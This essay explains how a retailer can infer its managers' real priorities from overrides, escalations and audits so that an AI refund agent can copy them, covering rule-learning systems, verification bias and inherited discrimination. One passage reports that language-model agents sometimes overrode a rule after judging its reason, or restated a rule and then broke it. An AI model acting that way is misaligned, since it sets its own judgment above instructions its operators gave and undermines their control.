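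An informed superior may also approve a proposal she wouldn't have chosen. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping. She holds back on minor matters to build a reputation for intervening only on important ones, which protects her subordinates' initiative. A support manager has less need for such a reputation with an agent, but she may hold back because editing is a nuisance. If she would have paid $20 and the agent proposes $18, she will probably approve it. The analyst should therefore read her approval as showing that $18 was close enough, and infer a range around it whose width depends on how much trouble an edit is.

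### What an escalation can mean

Suppose a customer at the American site claims $900 for a failed espresso machine, and a support manager passes the claim to finance. She may be unable to tell whether the machine was faulty or the customer misused it. She may know the answer but have no authority to pay more than $500. She may be fairly sure and authorised to pay, but think a $900 mistake is too expensive to risk. Or she may be confident that the retailer should pay, but want someone else's name on the decision in case anyone complains.

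Managers may escalate a decision because they lack knowledge or authority. These also cause overrides, and in both cases they reveal little about the manager's own priorities. Only escalation out of concern about the stakes shows how the retailer, or at least this manager, weighs the harm of an error against the time and effort of a second opinion. Escalation to avoid blame shows how the retailer treats people who make mistakes.

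Authority is usually the easiest of these to detect. If managers with a $500 approval limit escalate 10% of claims just under it and all claims just over it, the limit explains most of the difference, because the claims themselves hardly differ.

A well-run firm can have many escalations because its workers don't know how to solve every problem. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, argues that a hierarchy is a natural solution when it is hard to match problems with the people who know how to solve them. Workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the rest. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* used confidential 1992 census data on thousands of American law offices and found evidence consistent with a related model, in which firms gain by using costly knowledge more intensively.

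Suppose it would cost the retailer $600 a year to teach each of the refund desk's ten managers to judge electrical faults, or $6,000 in all. Sending a claim to a technician costs $60. If the desk gets 70 electrical claims a year, escalating all of them costs $4,200, which is cheaper than training. If it gets 150, escalating them costs $9,000, and training is cheaper. The escalations would then largely stop, although the retailer wouldn't have changed its mind about the value of customers or the harm of a wrong refund. An analyst who took the escalations as a sign of caution would wrongly conclude that the retailer had become less cautious.

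### The price implied by asking

For a manager who is weighing the stakes, there is a simple rule. She should escalate when

probability of error × cost of error > cost of asking

The probability is her chance of getting the case wrong on her own. If asking finance takes an hour of staff time in total, worth $60, and a mistake would cost $900, she should escalate once that chance exceeds 6.7%.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, derives a formal version for an AI agent that can either act or ask a person first. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect that a bracket is giving way. The robot is certain of the danger but unsure whether its supervisor cares about safety as well as speed. If the supervisor does, going ahead would do them 840 units of harm. Asking carries a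 penalty of 100. The threshold is the penalty for asking divided by the harm avoided minus the penalty for the supervisor's intervention (zero here). The robot should therefore ask if there is more than about a 12% chance (100 divided by 840) that its supervisor would want to stop it.

An analyst can use the rule to infer the cost a manager implicitly assigns to an error from when she escalates. If she starts to escalate when she is 5% doubtful, and asking costs $60, she is acting as if an error cost $1,200, because 5% of $1,200 is $60. This figure is a trade-off weight of the same kind as the $40 for loyalty, and an agent could use it to decide when to ask for help.

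A single escalation gives only a lower limit on the implied cost of an error. If she escalated at 5% doubt, the implied cost is at least $1,200. If she decided a similar case herself at 4%, it is at most $1,500. Both figures assume that escalating prevents the error. If finance catches only three-quarters of her mistakes, escalating at 5% doubt implies a cost of at least $1,600.

The larger difficulty is that the log doesn't record how unsure she was. The retailer could ask her to enter a provisional decision before she escalates, then count how often finance reverses it. If finance reverses 5% and is right to do so, her average chance of error on escalated cases was 5%. Some of those cases would have worried her more than others, so if she judges her own doubt accurately, her threshold for escalating must be below 5%, and $1,200 would be a minimum.

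### Whose cost the figure measures

The $1,200 may have little to do with what an error costs the retailer. Suppose the retailer's accounts show that a wrong decision on such a claim costs it about $200 on average, counting both false claims paid and customers lost. Since asking costs $60, managers should then escalate only when their doubt exceeds 30%. A manager who escalates at 5% is treating an error as about $1,000 worse than it is for the retailer, perhaps because she is counting the consequences for herself, such as an awkward meeting, a mark on her record or a smaller bonus.

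The cost of asking can be personal as well. Most of the $60 is the finance department's time. If escalating takes the manager five minutes, which she values at $5, and she considers only her own interests, a threshold of 5% implies that a mistake would cost her $100. The $1,200 figure would then be neither the retailer's cost nor the manager's, because it divides the retailer's cost of asking by a threshold that reflects the manager's own fear of being wrong.

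For *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about *defensive decisions*, in which a manager chooses an option that protects her over the one she believes is best for the organisation. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year were defensive. They were reporting on themselves, so the true share could well be higher. Defensive decisions were widespread at every level of the hierarchy. Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) reports that a negative attitude to errors and a lack of open communication contributed to them.

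*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about working conditions with an experiment that gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers chose defensively more often when they lacked both psychological safety (roughly, the sense that one can admit a mistake without punishment) and a leader who came across as authentic. Having either one made up for the lack of the other. The same manager, with the same view of what is best for the organisation, may therefore escalate more under one boss than under another.

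Defensive decisions take many forms, and these studies don't establish how many are escalations. Hajnal's *Bureaucratic incapacity in transition democracies* (2005) describes managers in Hungarian central government who avoided decisions by escalating them ever higher up the hierarchy. The paper is a draft of a preliminary case study, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence of how common the habit is.

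The retailer could test whether managers escalate to avoid blame by reducing the blame and keeping the stakes the same. It could promise a random half of its managers that, for three months, honest mistakes on claims under $500 won't count in their appraisals. If those managers escalate less than the others, part of the $1,200 reflected worry about being blamed. If both groups escalate equally often, either the managers were thinking of the retailer's interests or they didn't believe the promise.

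### Doubts that nobody escalates

Fear can also keep people from escalating, because raising a problem may be unpleasant in itself. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* and found that most had kept a concern from their bosses. According to Psych Safety's summary of the same title, 34 of them (85%) could recall keeping quiet about a concern that mattered to them because they didn't feel able to mention it. Roughly half were usually at ease speaking up. They most often withheld concerns about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor. All 40 came from part-time MBA classes at one university, so the 85% isn't an estimate for employees in general.

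NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three later studies, a laboratory experiment and two surveys, in which feeling powerless played a key part in keeping employees silent. If that is right, the people with the least power at the refund desk, such as new or temporary staff, may escalate too little even though they probably have the most to be unsure about.

Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate may keep quiet for a reason other than fear of punishment. In their model, passing on what he knows makes it easier for his superior to investigate, and a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. If their interests differ enough, he does better to say nothing. A support manager who is generous to her regular customers might not send finance even a claim that puzzles her, because finance might then start looking at the other claims she handles.

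Silence also makes sense when asking wouldn't change anything. In Tong's warehouse, the supervisor can't see the bracket. She believes there is a 30% chance of a hazard that would lose 840 and a 70% chance of a safe retrieval that would gain 430, so going ahead looks worth 49 on average. If she treats the robot's question as a formality, she tells it to carry on, so the robot gains nothing by asking and the stack falls. If she understands that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she stops it. Tong's result is theoretical, but it gives a practical reason for agents to ask sparingly. When an agent asks about everything, its reviewers learn to approve requests without much attention, as Claude Code's users seem to have done.

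For the analyst, the discomfort of asking adds another unknown to the threshold, which becomes

threshold = (cost of asking + discomfort of asking) / (cost of error + expected blame)

The manager who escalates at 5% doubt fits all three of these descriptions:

| Cost of error to the retailer | Expected blame | Discomfort of asking | Manager's threshold | Right threshold for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
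| $1,200 | $0 | $0 | 5% | 5% |
| $200 | $1,000 | $0 | 5% | 30% |
| $3,000 | $0 | $90 | 5% | 2% |

The last column assumes that the agent's questions also cost $60 of staff time. An agent that copied the manager's 5% would be right in the first row. In the second, it would keep sending finance claims that weren't worth the hour, and in the third it would decide claims it should have passed on. The manager behaves the same way in every row, so the retailer has to estimate the cost of an error from its own accounts before it can tell how much of her caution to copy.

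Missing escalations are a problem too. When a manager decides a claim herself, the log looks the same whether she was confident or afraid to ask. It holds even less about claims that never reach a reviewer. The interviews suggest that the gaps aren't random. Managers may readily escalate a dispute over a customer's broken kettle but say nothing about a supervisor who approves claims for friends.

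### Repeated escalations as a warning

When the same kind of case keeps going to finance, the cause may be how the retailer has organised the work. In *Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI*, LaPosta (2026) proposes treating repeated escalations, reversals, exception requests, rework and arguments over blame as an early warning of organisational illegibility. By this LaPosta means that work done by AI agents appears to run smoothly, but nobody can reconstruct how a decision was made, who could have changed it or who carries the risk. One version is "decision fog", where staff see the outcome but can't trace the steps behind it. Another is "knowledge drift", where expertise moves into prompts and tools while the documentation and training fall behind.

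A team that notices such a pattern maps the chain of decisions across people, tools and models, then looks for steps that have no explanation or no owner. It traces these to particular people and documents, and updates the instructions, tests and escalation rules. Suppose managers keep escalating claims in which the agent has offered store credit instead of cash. The team might discover that someone added this preference to the agent's instructions in March without telling anyone. The escalations would then be a sign that managers didn't know whether they were allowed to overrule the new instruction, rather than evidence of how much they value cash refunds.

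LaPosta considers the procedure to have failed for a workflow if the time staff need to explain a decision doesn't fall by 30% after two rounds. LaPosta also expects it to work poorly where the conflict comes from scarce resources, personal dislikes or outside constraints. The proposal is a one-page abstract by an independent researcher with no test data, so it isn't known how often repeated escalations are a sign of illegibility. Garicano's model gives a reason to doubt that link, because a firm that sensibly leaves electrical faults to a technician will escalate them every week for years.

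Finance's answers can help show why managers escalate. If the answers depend on facts that the managers couldn't have judged, such as whether a heating element had burned out, the managers probably lacked knowledge. If finance gives the same answer almost every time, managers must know by now what it will be, so they are probably escalating because they lack authority or want protection from blame. The retailer could raise their limit and see whether the escalations stop. If similar claims get different answers depending on who is on duty in finance, nobody has settled the rule, or the people answering want different things.

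These comparisons work only if finance considers the claims it receives. Suppose it approves 58 of 60 late returns, most of them within a minute. The managers may have been right 58 times, or finance may be assuming that a manager who escalates a claim has already checked it. The retailer can find out by planting faulty claims among the escalations, as it did with the agent's proposals.

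## Turning corrections into written rules for an agent

The estimates so far are numbers, such as $40 for loyalty. But an agent built on a large language model takes most of its guidance in words, and the firm using it usually can't retrain it. Several research groups therefore have a language model turn logged corrections into written rules for the agent.

Managers can check a written rule more easily than a coefficient. A support manager can read "credit £20 for a third late parcel" and say that it's wrong. But a written rule can omit the trade-off weight. "Be generous to long-standing customers" leaves the agent to decide how generous to be, whereas "treat a long-standing customer's claim as if it were $40 smaller" keeps the weight.

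### How Decision Context works

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, describe a system that writes such rules for agents that use software tools. Suppose the refund agent offers £8 for a late parcel. The manager types "That's wrong, make it £15", then "Actually £20, it's her third late parcel this year", and finally "Fine, send it". The system would handle this in six steps:

1. It classifies each message as a correction, an acceptance or a new request. It looks first for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and uses a language model if they don't settle the matter.
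2. It groups one person's corrections in one conversation into a chain, which ends when that person accepts the result. The £15 and the £20 belong to the same chain, so only the £20 counts.
3. A language model compiles the chain into a command, such as "Credit £20 for a late parcel if it is the customer's third this year". It also labels the rule as one about format or one about content.
4. The model gives the rule a trigger, which is the point at which knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. Here, that is just after the agent looks up the customer's past deliveries.
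5. The system stores who made the correction. A later correction by the same person replaces the earlier one, and the system flags rules on which different people disagree.
6. It supplies the rule when the agent needs it. Format rules, and rules that match the opening request, go in at the start. After each tool call, the system compares what the agent has found so far with the triggers, and adds any rule that now applies.

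The last step is there because an ordinary search can miss relevant rules. A customer who complains about a late parcel may not mention the two earlier ones, so a search based on her complaint could miss the rule. Format rules are even harder to find this way, because "write sums in pounds" has nothing in common with a message about a kettle.

The system also writes rules from the agent's own failures, such as a tool call that works only on the second attempt. Those rules are mostly about how to use the tools, so they reveal little about what the organisation values.

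### What the 95% measures

Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested the system on DC-Bench, a set of 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. In each, an agent does a task about one company, receives corrections, and then gets a similar task about another company. They ran every scenario five times. GPT-4 scored the results against a checklist of three to eight items, and automatic checks gave a zero for certain faults, such as using a data source that the correction had ruled out.

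| What the agent received | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 10% |
| Passages retrieved from old logs | 55% |
| Retrieval from linked records of past decisions | 70% |
| The same, plus rules from failed tool calls | 82% |
| Compiled rules with triggers | 95% |

The agents followed rules phrased as commands, but often ignored corrections given as raw text. When Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence reason to each rule, compliance stayed flat or fell slightly, because the model sometimes overrode the rule after evaluating the reason. This is a problem for a firm, since people can often tell from the reason when a rule shouldn't apply. The retailer could keep the reasons in its managers' copy of the rules and leave them out of the agent's copy.

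The 95% comes from favourable conditions. Vahdat and Vaezipoor wrote the system, the corrections and the checklists, and the simulated tools returned prepared answers. Each version of the system added several features at once, so the test doesn't show which produced the final 13 points.

The test also measures only whether the agent obeyed corrections whose meaning and scope the test's designers already knew. A retailer trying to discover the priorities it follows in practice has no such answers to check against. If the clerks at Kerr's insurance company had corrected an agent until it paid every doubtful claim, Decision Context could have scored full marks by preserving their habit.

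Even obeying rules seems to be harder when the corrections come from real work. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) took corrections from 32 long transcripts of people working with coding agents and built 19 new tasks to test whether agents would follow them. Across six models, agents met 31.6% of the preferences when given no rules and 55.0% when given the whole list. Compliance rose to 70.1% when each relevant rule came with conditions and the system checked the agent's work against it. The tasks and models differ from those in DC-Bench, and there were only 29 preferences to check, so these results can't be compared precisely with the earlier 95%. But agents did sometimes repeat a rule in their plan and then break it.

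### Learning from edits that nobody explains

Decision Context works best when someone says what was wrong. At the refund desk, a manager may just change £8 to £20 without saying why, so the system has to infer the preference from the edit alone.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method for turning corrections into written preferences, called CIPHER, as part of a framework called PRELUDE. After each substantial user edit, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar past documents, merges the preferences it inferred from them and adds the result to the agent's instructions.

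In the tests, GPT-4 played a user whose preferences depended on the type of document. Over 200 documents, CIPHER cut editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. But when a text-similarity program compared the preferences inferred by the version that saved the most editing on emails with the four possible ones, it picked the right one only 36% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Because a program did the matching, the true figure may be higher. So an agent can apparently save people a lot of work without a good description of what they want.

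CIPHER also counts a barely edited draft as a success and stores the preference behind it for reuse. This is reasonable if people read the drafts, but if managers approve most credits unread, each unread approval would reinforce any mistaken preference behind the draft.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked from choices between two texts instead of edits. Constitutional AI trains a model using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and their method runs the other way, from choices to a list. A correction can supply such a choice, because the manager preferred the £20 reply to the £8 one. The method has five steps:

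1. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. The program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, to see how often it picks the option that the person chose.
5. The program discards principles that don't help, as well as any that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the best of the rest.

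Findeis and colleagues reversed the choices in a set of human judgements to test whether the method could learn preferences that a model doesn't already share. They gave the method 65 reversed pairs and tested the resulting list of rules on other reversed pairs. GPT-4o predicted 66% of the reversed choices with the list and 27% without it. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same list. How well written rules work therefore depends partly on the model, so the retailer should retest its rules whenever it changes models.

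If claims about a third late parcel make up 3% of the total at the refund desk, the 10% cut-off would discard a principle about them, however strongly managers felt. The retailer could lower the cut-off or run the method on late-parcel claims alone.

Findeis and colleagues also warn that different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that anyone followed the principles. Some lists they extracted from ordinary human choices favoured wordy or redundant answers, which the people choosing probably never intended. A principle extracted this way is an implied criterion expressed in words rather than as a coefficient.

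### Records that show where a rule applies

Better records can rule out some of the competing explanations. The CHAP format that Shahid and colleagues propose includes a field for whether an edit kept the original decision. If it did, the edit usually calls for a rule about wording; otherwise, it usually calls for a rule about what to decide. The record also lists the policies involved, so an analyst can sort the answers by policy clause. If managers keep replacing decisions made under a clause, the clause may be ambiguous. If they keep rewording the replies, it may just need a better template.

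The field holds only one answer per override, even when a manager changes both the apology and the credit, so the retailer should ask the question about each change.

CHAP also lets successive versions of a draft share an identifier. If one manager raises a credit to £15 and a second raises it to £20, the analyst can see that both edits belong to the same decision and won't count them as two independent cases of generosity.

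These fields describe the current case, but a rule also needs a record of where it fails. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that companies give AI systems the procedure without the exceptions that experienced staff have learned. They propose a format called O-I-B-A-R, after its five fields: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT.

In one of Li and Zhao's examples, the judgement being examined (OPEN) is that an agent should acknowledge a customer's feelings before discussing solutions when she disputes a price or refund. This works when the customer is upset and hasn't yet said what she wants (IS). It fails when she keeps asking for a figure and gets more sympathy (BUT). Li and Zhao then look for the one difference between the two cases, which is the kind of response the customer needs. Until the agent knows which kind, it has a specific question to answer, a state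 they call a suspension. "Escalate if you can't tell whether the customer wants to be heard or wants a figure" is much clearer than "escalate complex cases".

The agent then acts (ACTION), and the outcome (RESULT) supports the rule, leads to a changed threshold, or reveals a factor nobody had recorded. For instance, if the customer rejects the figure because similar customers got more, the retailer may need to record fairness as well.

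A BUT entry has to describe a real failure. "This may not work if the customer isn't upset" only restates the rule in reverse. Li and Zhao acknowledge that the underlying idea is old. In 1970 the computer scientist Patrick Winston showed that a program could learn a concept from *near misses*, examples that fail to fit it in only a few respects. Li and Zhao haven't tested whether their format improves decisions, but they explain how to test it.

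### One correction, two rules

The late-parcel correction shows why a near miss is so useful. The manager raised the policy's 10% credit to £20 for a six-year customer whose £80 order came nine days late, her third late parcel of the year. That one decision supports at least two rules:

- Broad: when a parcel is at least nine days late, credit £20.
- Narrow: when a parcel is at least nine days late and is the customer's third late parcel this year, credit £20.

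Where a rule doesn't apply, the agent falls back on the policy's 10%. The next case may or may not help choose between them.

| Next £80 order from a six-year customer | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nine days late, third late parcel this year | £20 | £20 |
| Two days late, first late parcel this year | £8 | £8 |
| Nine days late, first late parcel this year | £20 | £8 |

Only the third case can distinguish between the two rules. If the manager credits £20, the number of late parcels wasn't essential. If she credits £8, the broad rule is wrong, and the agent needs to check how many parcels were late before it proposes a sum. If she credits £14, both rules give the wrong amount, and the credit may rise with each late parcel. A hundred repeats of the first case would make either rule look reliable but wouldn't help to choose between them.

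The manager should enter a sum before she sees the agent's proposal, so that she doesn't just approve the £8. Even then, one answer isn't conclusive. If managers follow their usual rule 80% of the time and otherwise give the answer that the other rule predicts, one deciding case favours a rule by 4 to 1, and three independent cases that agree favour it by 64 to 1.

Her typed reason, "Third time since January. Don't want to lose her", helps but doesn't settle the question. The first sentence supports the narrow rule. The second suggests she was worried about losing the customer, and she might also worry about losing someone whose first late parcel was a birthday present.

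The entry also contains four facts that could each be a condition of the rule: the value of the order, the length of the delay, the customer's six years with the company and the earlier late parcels. Each is either required or not, so the correction fits 2⁴ = 16 rules. The manager's decisions on four more cases, each changing one fact, would identify the right rule if the manager is consistent and the rule is a simple list of requirements.

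These cases could mislead if either of two facts is enough for the same decision. Suppose she pays £20 if the parcel is the customer's third to arrive late or if the customer has been with the company for six years. Removing one of these facts at a time would never change her answer, so both would look irrelevant. A fifth case, with a new customer's first late parcel, would expose the mistake.

### Choosing a scope before the evidence is in

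The agent needs a rule to follow while the retailer waits for the deciding case. If 100 parcels a month arrive at least nine days late, all from £80 orders, and five of them are a customer's third, the broad rule costs an extra £1,200 a month and the narrow one £60. Starting with the narrow rule makes sense because managers who think it too narrow can raise the £8 proposals, which produces the missing evidence, but the retailer can't easily take back credits it has already paid. If underpaying were the worse mistake, as with refunds for a dangerous product, it would be better to start with the broad rule.

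Zhou and colleagues' system is stricter. If the scope of a correction remains unclear, the system leaves the rule inactive and doesn't show it to the agent. This avoids applying the correction too broadly, but the agent may repeat a mistake that someone has already corrected.

Applying a learned rule too broadly does more harm on some tasks than on others. Gao and colleagues also tried agents that inferred a single preference for all documents. Compared with learning nothing, this reduced editing by 14 to 21% on emails but increased it by 20 to 35% on summaries. In one DC-Bench scenario about applying a rule where it doesn't belong, the agent passed every time with no memory, but failed every time with three of the four earlier versions of Decision Context. It passed with the final version.

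When two similar cases do need different treatment, the agent needs one rule with a condition instead of two competing rules. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) build this into a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. When the agent fails a task at a simulated bank's support desk, it sees the correct sequence of actions and writes a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". If nearly identical situations call for different actions, it merges the rules and adds a condition it can observe. For the refund desk, the merged rule might read: "When a parcel is at least nine days late, credit £20 if it is the customer's third this year, otherwise 10%."

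With these corrections, one model's success rate rose to 2.6 times its baseline, and a stronger model's rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. But the agents were retrying the same 97 tasks, so the gains mainly show that they could reuse a corrected solution.

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) provides better evidence that rules can carry over to new cases. Its system turned corrections on 299 questions into reusable procedures, then answered 1,201 other questions. The share of answer tables that were exactly right rose from 52.6% to 68.5%. But the corrections came from reference answers, and no reference answer exists for a question like how much compensation a third late parcel deserves.

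The retailer can at least check a new rule against old decisions. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a setup in which a language model drafts a rule, such as one requiring a receipt for claims above 500 francs, and a separate program tests it on cases the model hasn't seen. The program reports any case that came out right before and now comes out wrong, and a person decides whether to adopt the rule. At the refund desk, the broad rule would fail this check if the log held several first late parcels for which managers had deliberately paid 10%. If the log held no such cases, the rule would pass without being tested on them.

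Li and Zhao offer a way to judge how many uneventful cases are enough. If *T* cases in a row reveal no new factor, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next case will reveal one is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*T*)

After 60 such cases the limit is about 4.9%, and after 300 it is about 1%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that the mix of cases stays the same, and that someone notices and reports every exception. Li and Zhao especially doubt the last assumption. People may report fewer failures if a permanent record links them to their mistakes. The rules would then look settled only because people weren't reporting exceptions.

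## Bias and missing cases in the record

A rule can also look settled because the cases that would have been exceptions to it never reached a reviewer. The log is usually not a fair sample of what the retailer's managers would decide, though the methods so far mostly treat it as one. Adding more entries of the same kind makes the estimate look more precise but leaves it biased.

### Cases that nobody reviewed

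Suppose the refund agent approves 1,000 refunds in a month but first sends the 100 it is least sure about to a manager. The manager rejects 30, and nobody checks the other 900. The agent's error rate could then be calculated from the log as 30% of the reviewed refunds or 3% of all refunds.

The retailer then has a manager examine 45 of the 900 (5%), picked at random. She finds 9 of them unacceptable, or one in five.

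| | Refunds | Unacceptable | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Not reviewed | 900 | About 180 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | About 210 | 21% |

The 30% is too high because the agent sent its most doubtful cases, and the 3% is too low because it counts every unreviewed refund as acceptable. The audit also shows that the agent's doubts poorly predict which refunds are unacceptable. Managers saw only 30 of about 210 unacceptable refunds, or one in seven, but from the log alone it would seem that they saw them all. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on diagnostic tests, whose accuracy is easy to misjudge when only selected patients get a definitive test.

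With only 45 refunds audited, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 100 to about 300 unacceptable refunds among the 900, which puts the overall rate between 13% and 33%. Auditing 180 refunds would roughly halve that range. Even the small audit is far better than none, because without it the overall rate could be anywhere from 3%, if all 900 were good, to 93%, if all were bad.

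The retailer still needs an audit, because it cannot safely assume that unreviewed refunds are like reviewed ones with the same recorded details. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that allow a single estimate. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded details, the missing ones are no different from the rest. This can fail if the person selecting cases saw something that the data omit, and the paper then gives only a range of possible answers. The second is that every kind of case had some chance of selection. This fails at the refund desk, because the agent never sends a manager the refunds it is confident about.

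### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Sometimes even a reviewed case has no outcome to check, because the decision prevented anyone from observing one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, explains this with bail. The judge has to release a defendant for the court to learn whether he would return for trial. If an algorithm would have released someone whom the judge detained, nobody can tell whether the algorithm or the judge was right. An analyst also can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files, since the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file. Judges may also care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts.

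Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called *contraction*, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose the retailer assigns claims by rota and later learns which paid claims were false. A lenient reviewer pays 90 of 100 claims, 12 of them false. A stricter one pays 80 of 100, 8 of them false. To test a model, the analyst has it refuse ten of the lenient reviewer's 90. If seven of those ten were false, five false claims remain among the 80, compared with eight among the stricter reviewer's 80, so the model did better at the same refusal rate. The analyst knows every outcome because the lenient reviewer paid all 90.

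Contraction can't test the model on claims that even the lenient reviewer refused. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual statistical corrections fail for the same reason. They require every case to have had some chance of entering the data, but cases that are very easy to refuse never enter it. If every manager refuses to pay for scorched pans, reweighting the log can't show what would have happened if they had paid.

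### Designing the audit

A random audit gives every case a chance of review, but the chances needn't be equal. The retailer could audit 20% of refunds above £100 and 2% of the rest, then count each audited large refund five times and each audited small one 50 times, a method called *inverse propensity weighting*. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that the results can vary widely when the chance of selection is small. In this example, one bad refund found in the 2% group adds 50 to the estimated number of bad refunds.

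The audit should include claims that the agent refused, because a refused customer may give up without any manager hearing of it. The auditor should also decide each claim before seeing the agent's proposal, because reviewers often approve proposals without reading them. Even then, the audit shows only what a manager would have decided. To learn what a refund would have achieved, the retailer would have to pay some doubtful claims at random. An audit of claims also misses customers who never complained.

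### Decisions that discriminate

Random sampling corrects for which cases people see, but not for prejudice in how they decide them. When St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated the first stage of its admissions by copying its own selectors' decisions, the program reproduced their prejudice.

*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes how a program came to select applicants for interview. A member of staff, Dr Franglen, analysed how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. Franglen hoped to save work and remove inconsistencies, the benefit Bowman claimed for fitted rules. But the program also gave women and people from ethnic minorities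 less chance of an interview, whatever their academic record, because the selectors had done so. The high correlation looked like evidence that the program worked, but it partly reflected how closely the program reproduced the selectors' discrimination.

Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, which may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year. A minister confirmed in UK Parliament's *St. George's medical school* that the school accepted the allegations as proven. A comparison with other schools wouldn't have raised suspicion, because 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster.

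### Why deleting the attribute doesn't work

The St George's application form didn't ask about race, so there was no race field to delete. The program worked out race from surname and place of birth. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the term *redundant encodings*, from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, for cases like this in which other data also reveal membership of a protected group. A postcode can also reveal it.

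Suppose managers at the refund desk approve 60% of claims from one ethnic group and 90% of everyone else's, although the claims are equally good. Half the customers live in district A, where 80% belong to that group, and half in district B, where 10% do. An analyst removes ethnicity from the data and fits a rule to postcode alone.

| | Managers' approval rate | Rule's approval rate |
|---|---|---|
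| District A | 66% | 66% |
| District B | 87% | 87% |
| Members of the group | 60% | 68% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 83% |

Deleting ethnicity cuts the gap between the groups from 30 percentage points to 15. It also harms people in district A who don't belong to the group, by lowering their chance of approval from 90% to 66%.

Deleting the postcode as well might not be enough. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes *simple proxies*, where one feature reveals the attribute, from *complex proxies*, where several features together reveal it. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a person's name on a CV or their browsing history can reveal their gender.

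A proxy can be what people were reacting to. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other factors, it found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to get a place. Whether an applicant's surname was European predicted the result better than the applicant's ethnicity did, so an analyst who deleted ethnicity but kept surnames would have kept the better predictor.

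Removing every proxy also removes some useful information. District A's courier might be careless, for example, so that its customers really do receive more broken parcels. Barocas and Selbst note that withholding such variables often removes criteria that justifiably bear on the decision.

An alternative is to keep ethnicity in the data while fitting the rule, then have the agent treat everyone as if they belonged to the favoured group. In the example above, the model would attribute the whole 30-point gap to ethnicity and none to postcode, and the agent would approve 90% of claims in both districts. But the retailer would need to know its customers' ethnicity. Few customers will want to tell a shop this, and data protection law may restrict it. The commission had the same difficulty and recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form, which Lowry and Macpherson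 found ironic. The method also fails if managers react to surnames rather than ethnicity and the model includes surnames, because the prejudice would then remain in the surname weights.

The retailer can avoid some of these problems by using pairs of invented claims, like those for testing whether loyalty is a proxy. If managers pay Emily Clarke more often than Adaeze Okafor for the same broken kettle, the retailer can tell that its log is unsafe to copy without knowing any customer's ethnicity.

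### Predicting decisions or predicting outcomes

Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that whether a model trained on biased decisions has the same bias depends on what it learns to predict. Their main example is police searches, but the argument also applies to refund fraud.

Managers judge how suspicious a caller sounds, but the log doesn't record this. Suppose that in every ethnic group, a third of callers have a 10% chance of lying, a third have a 30% chance and a third have a 50% chance. Suppose also that managers investigate most callers only if the chance is at least 40%, but investigate members of one group if it is at least 20%. The retailer finds out whether a claim was false only if somebody investigates it.

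| What the model predicts | Distrusted group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a manager investigates | 67% | 33% |
| Fraud, using investigated claims only | 40% | 50% |
| Fraud, counting uninvestigated claims as honest | 27% | 17% |
| True rate of fraud | 30% | 30% |

A model trained to predict the managers' decisions reproduces their prejudice against one group of customers. A model trained to predict fraud using only the investigated claims is biased against the other customers instead. The managers investigated those customers only when they sounded very suspicious, so a high share of those investigations found fraud. Counting every uninvestigated claim as honest brings the original bias back.

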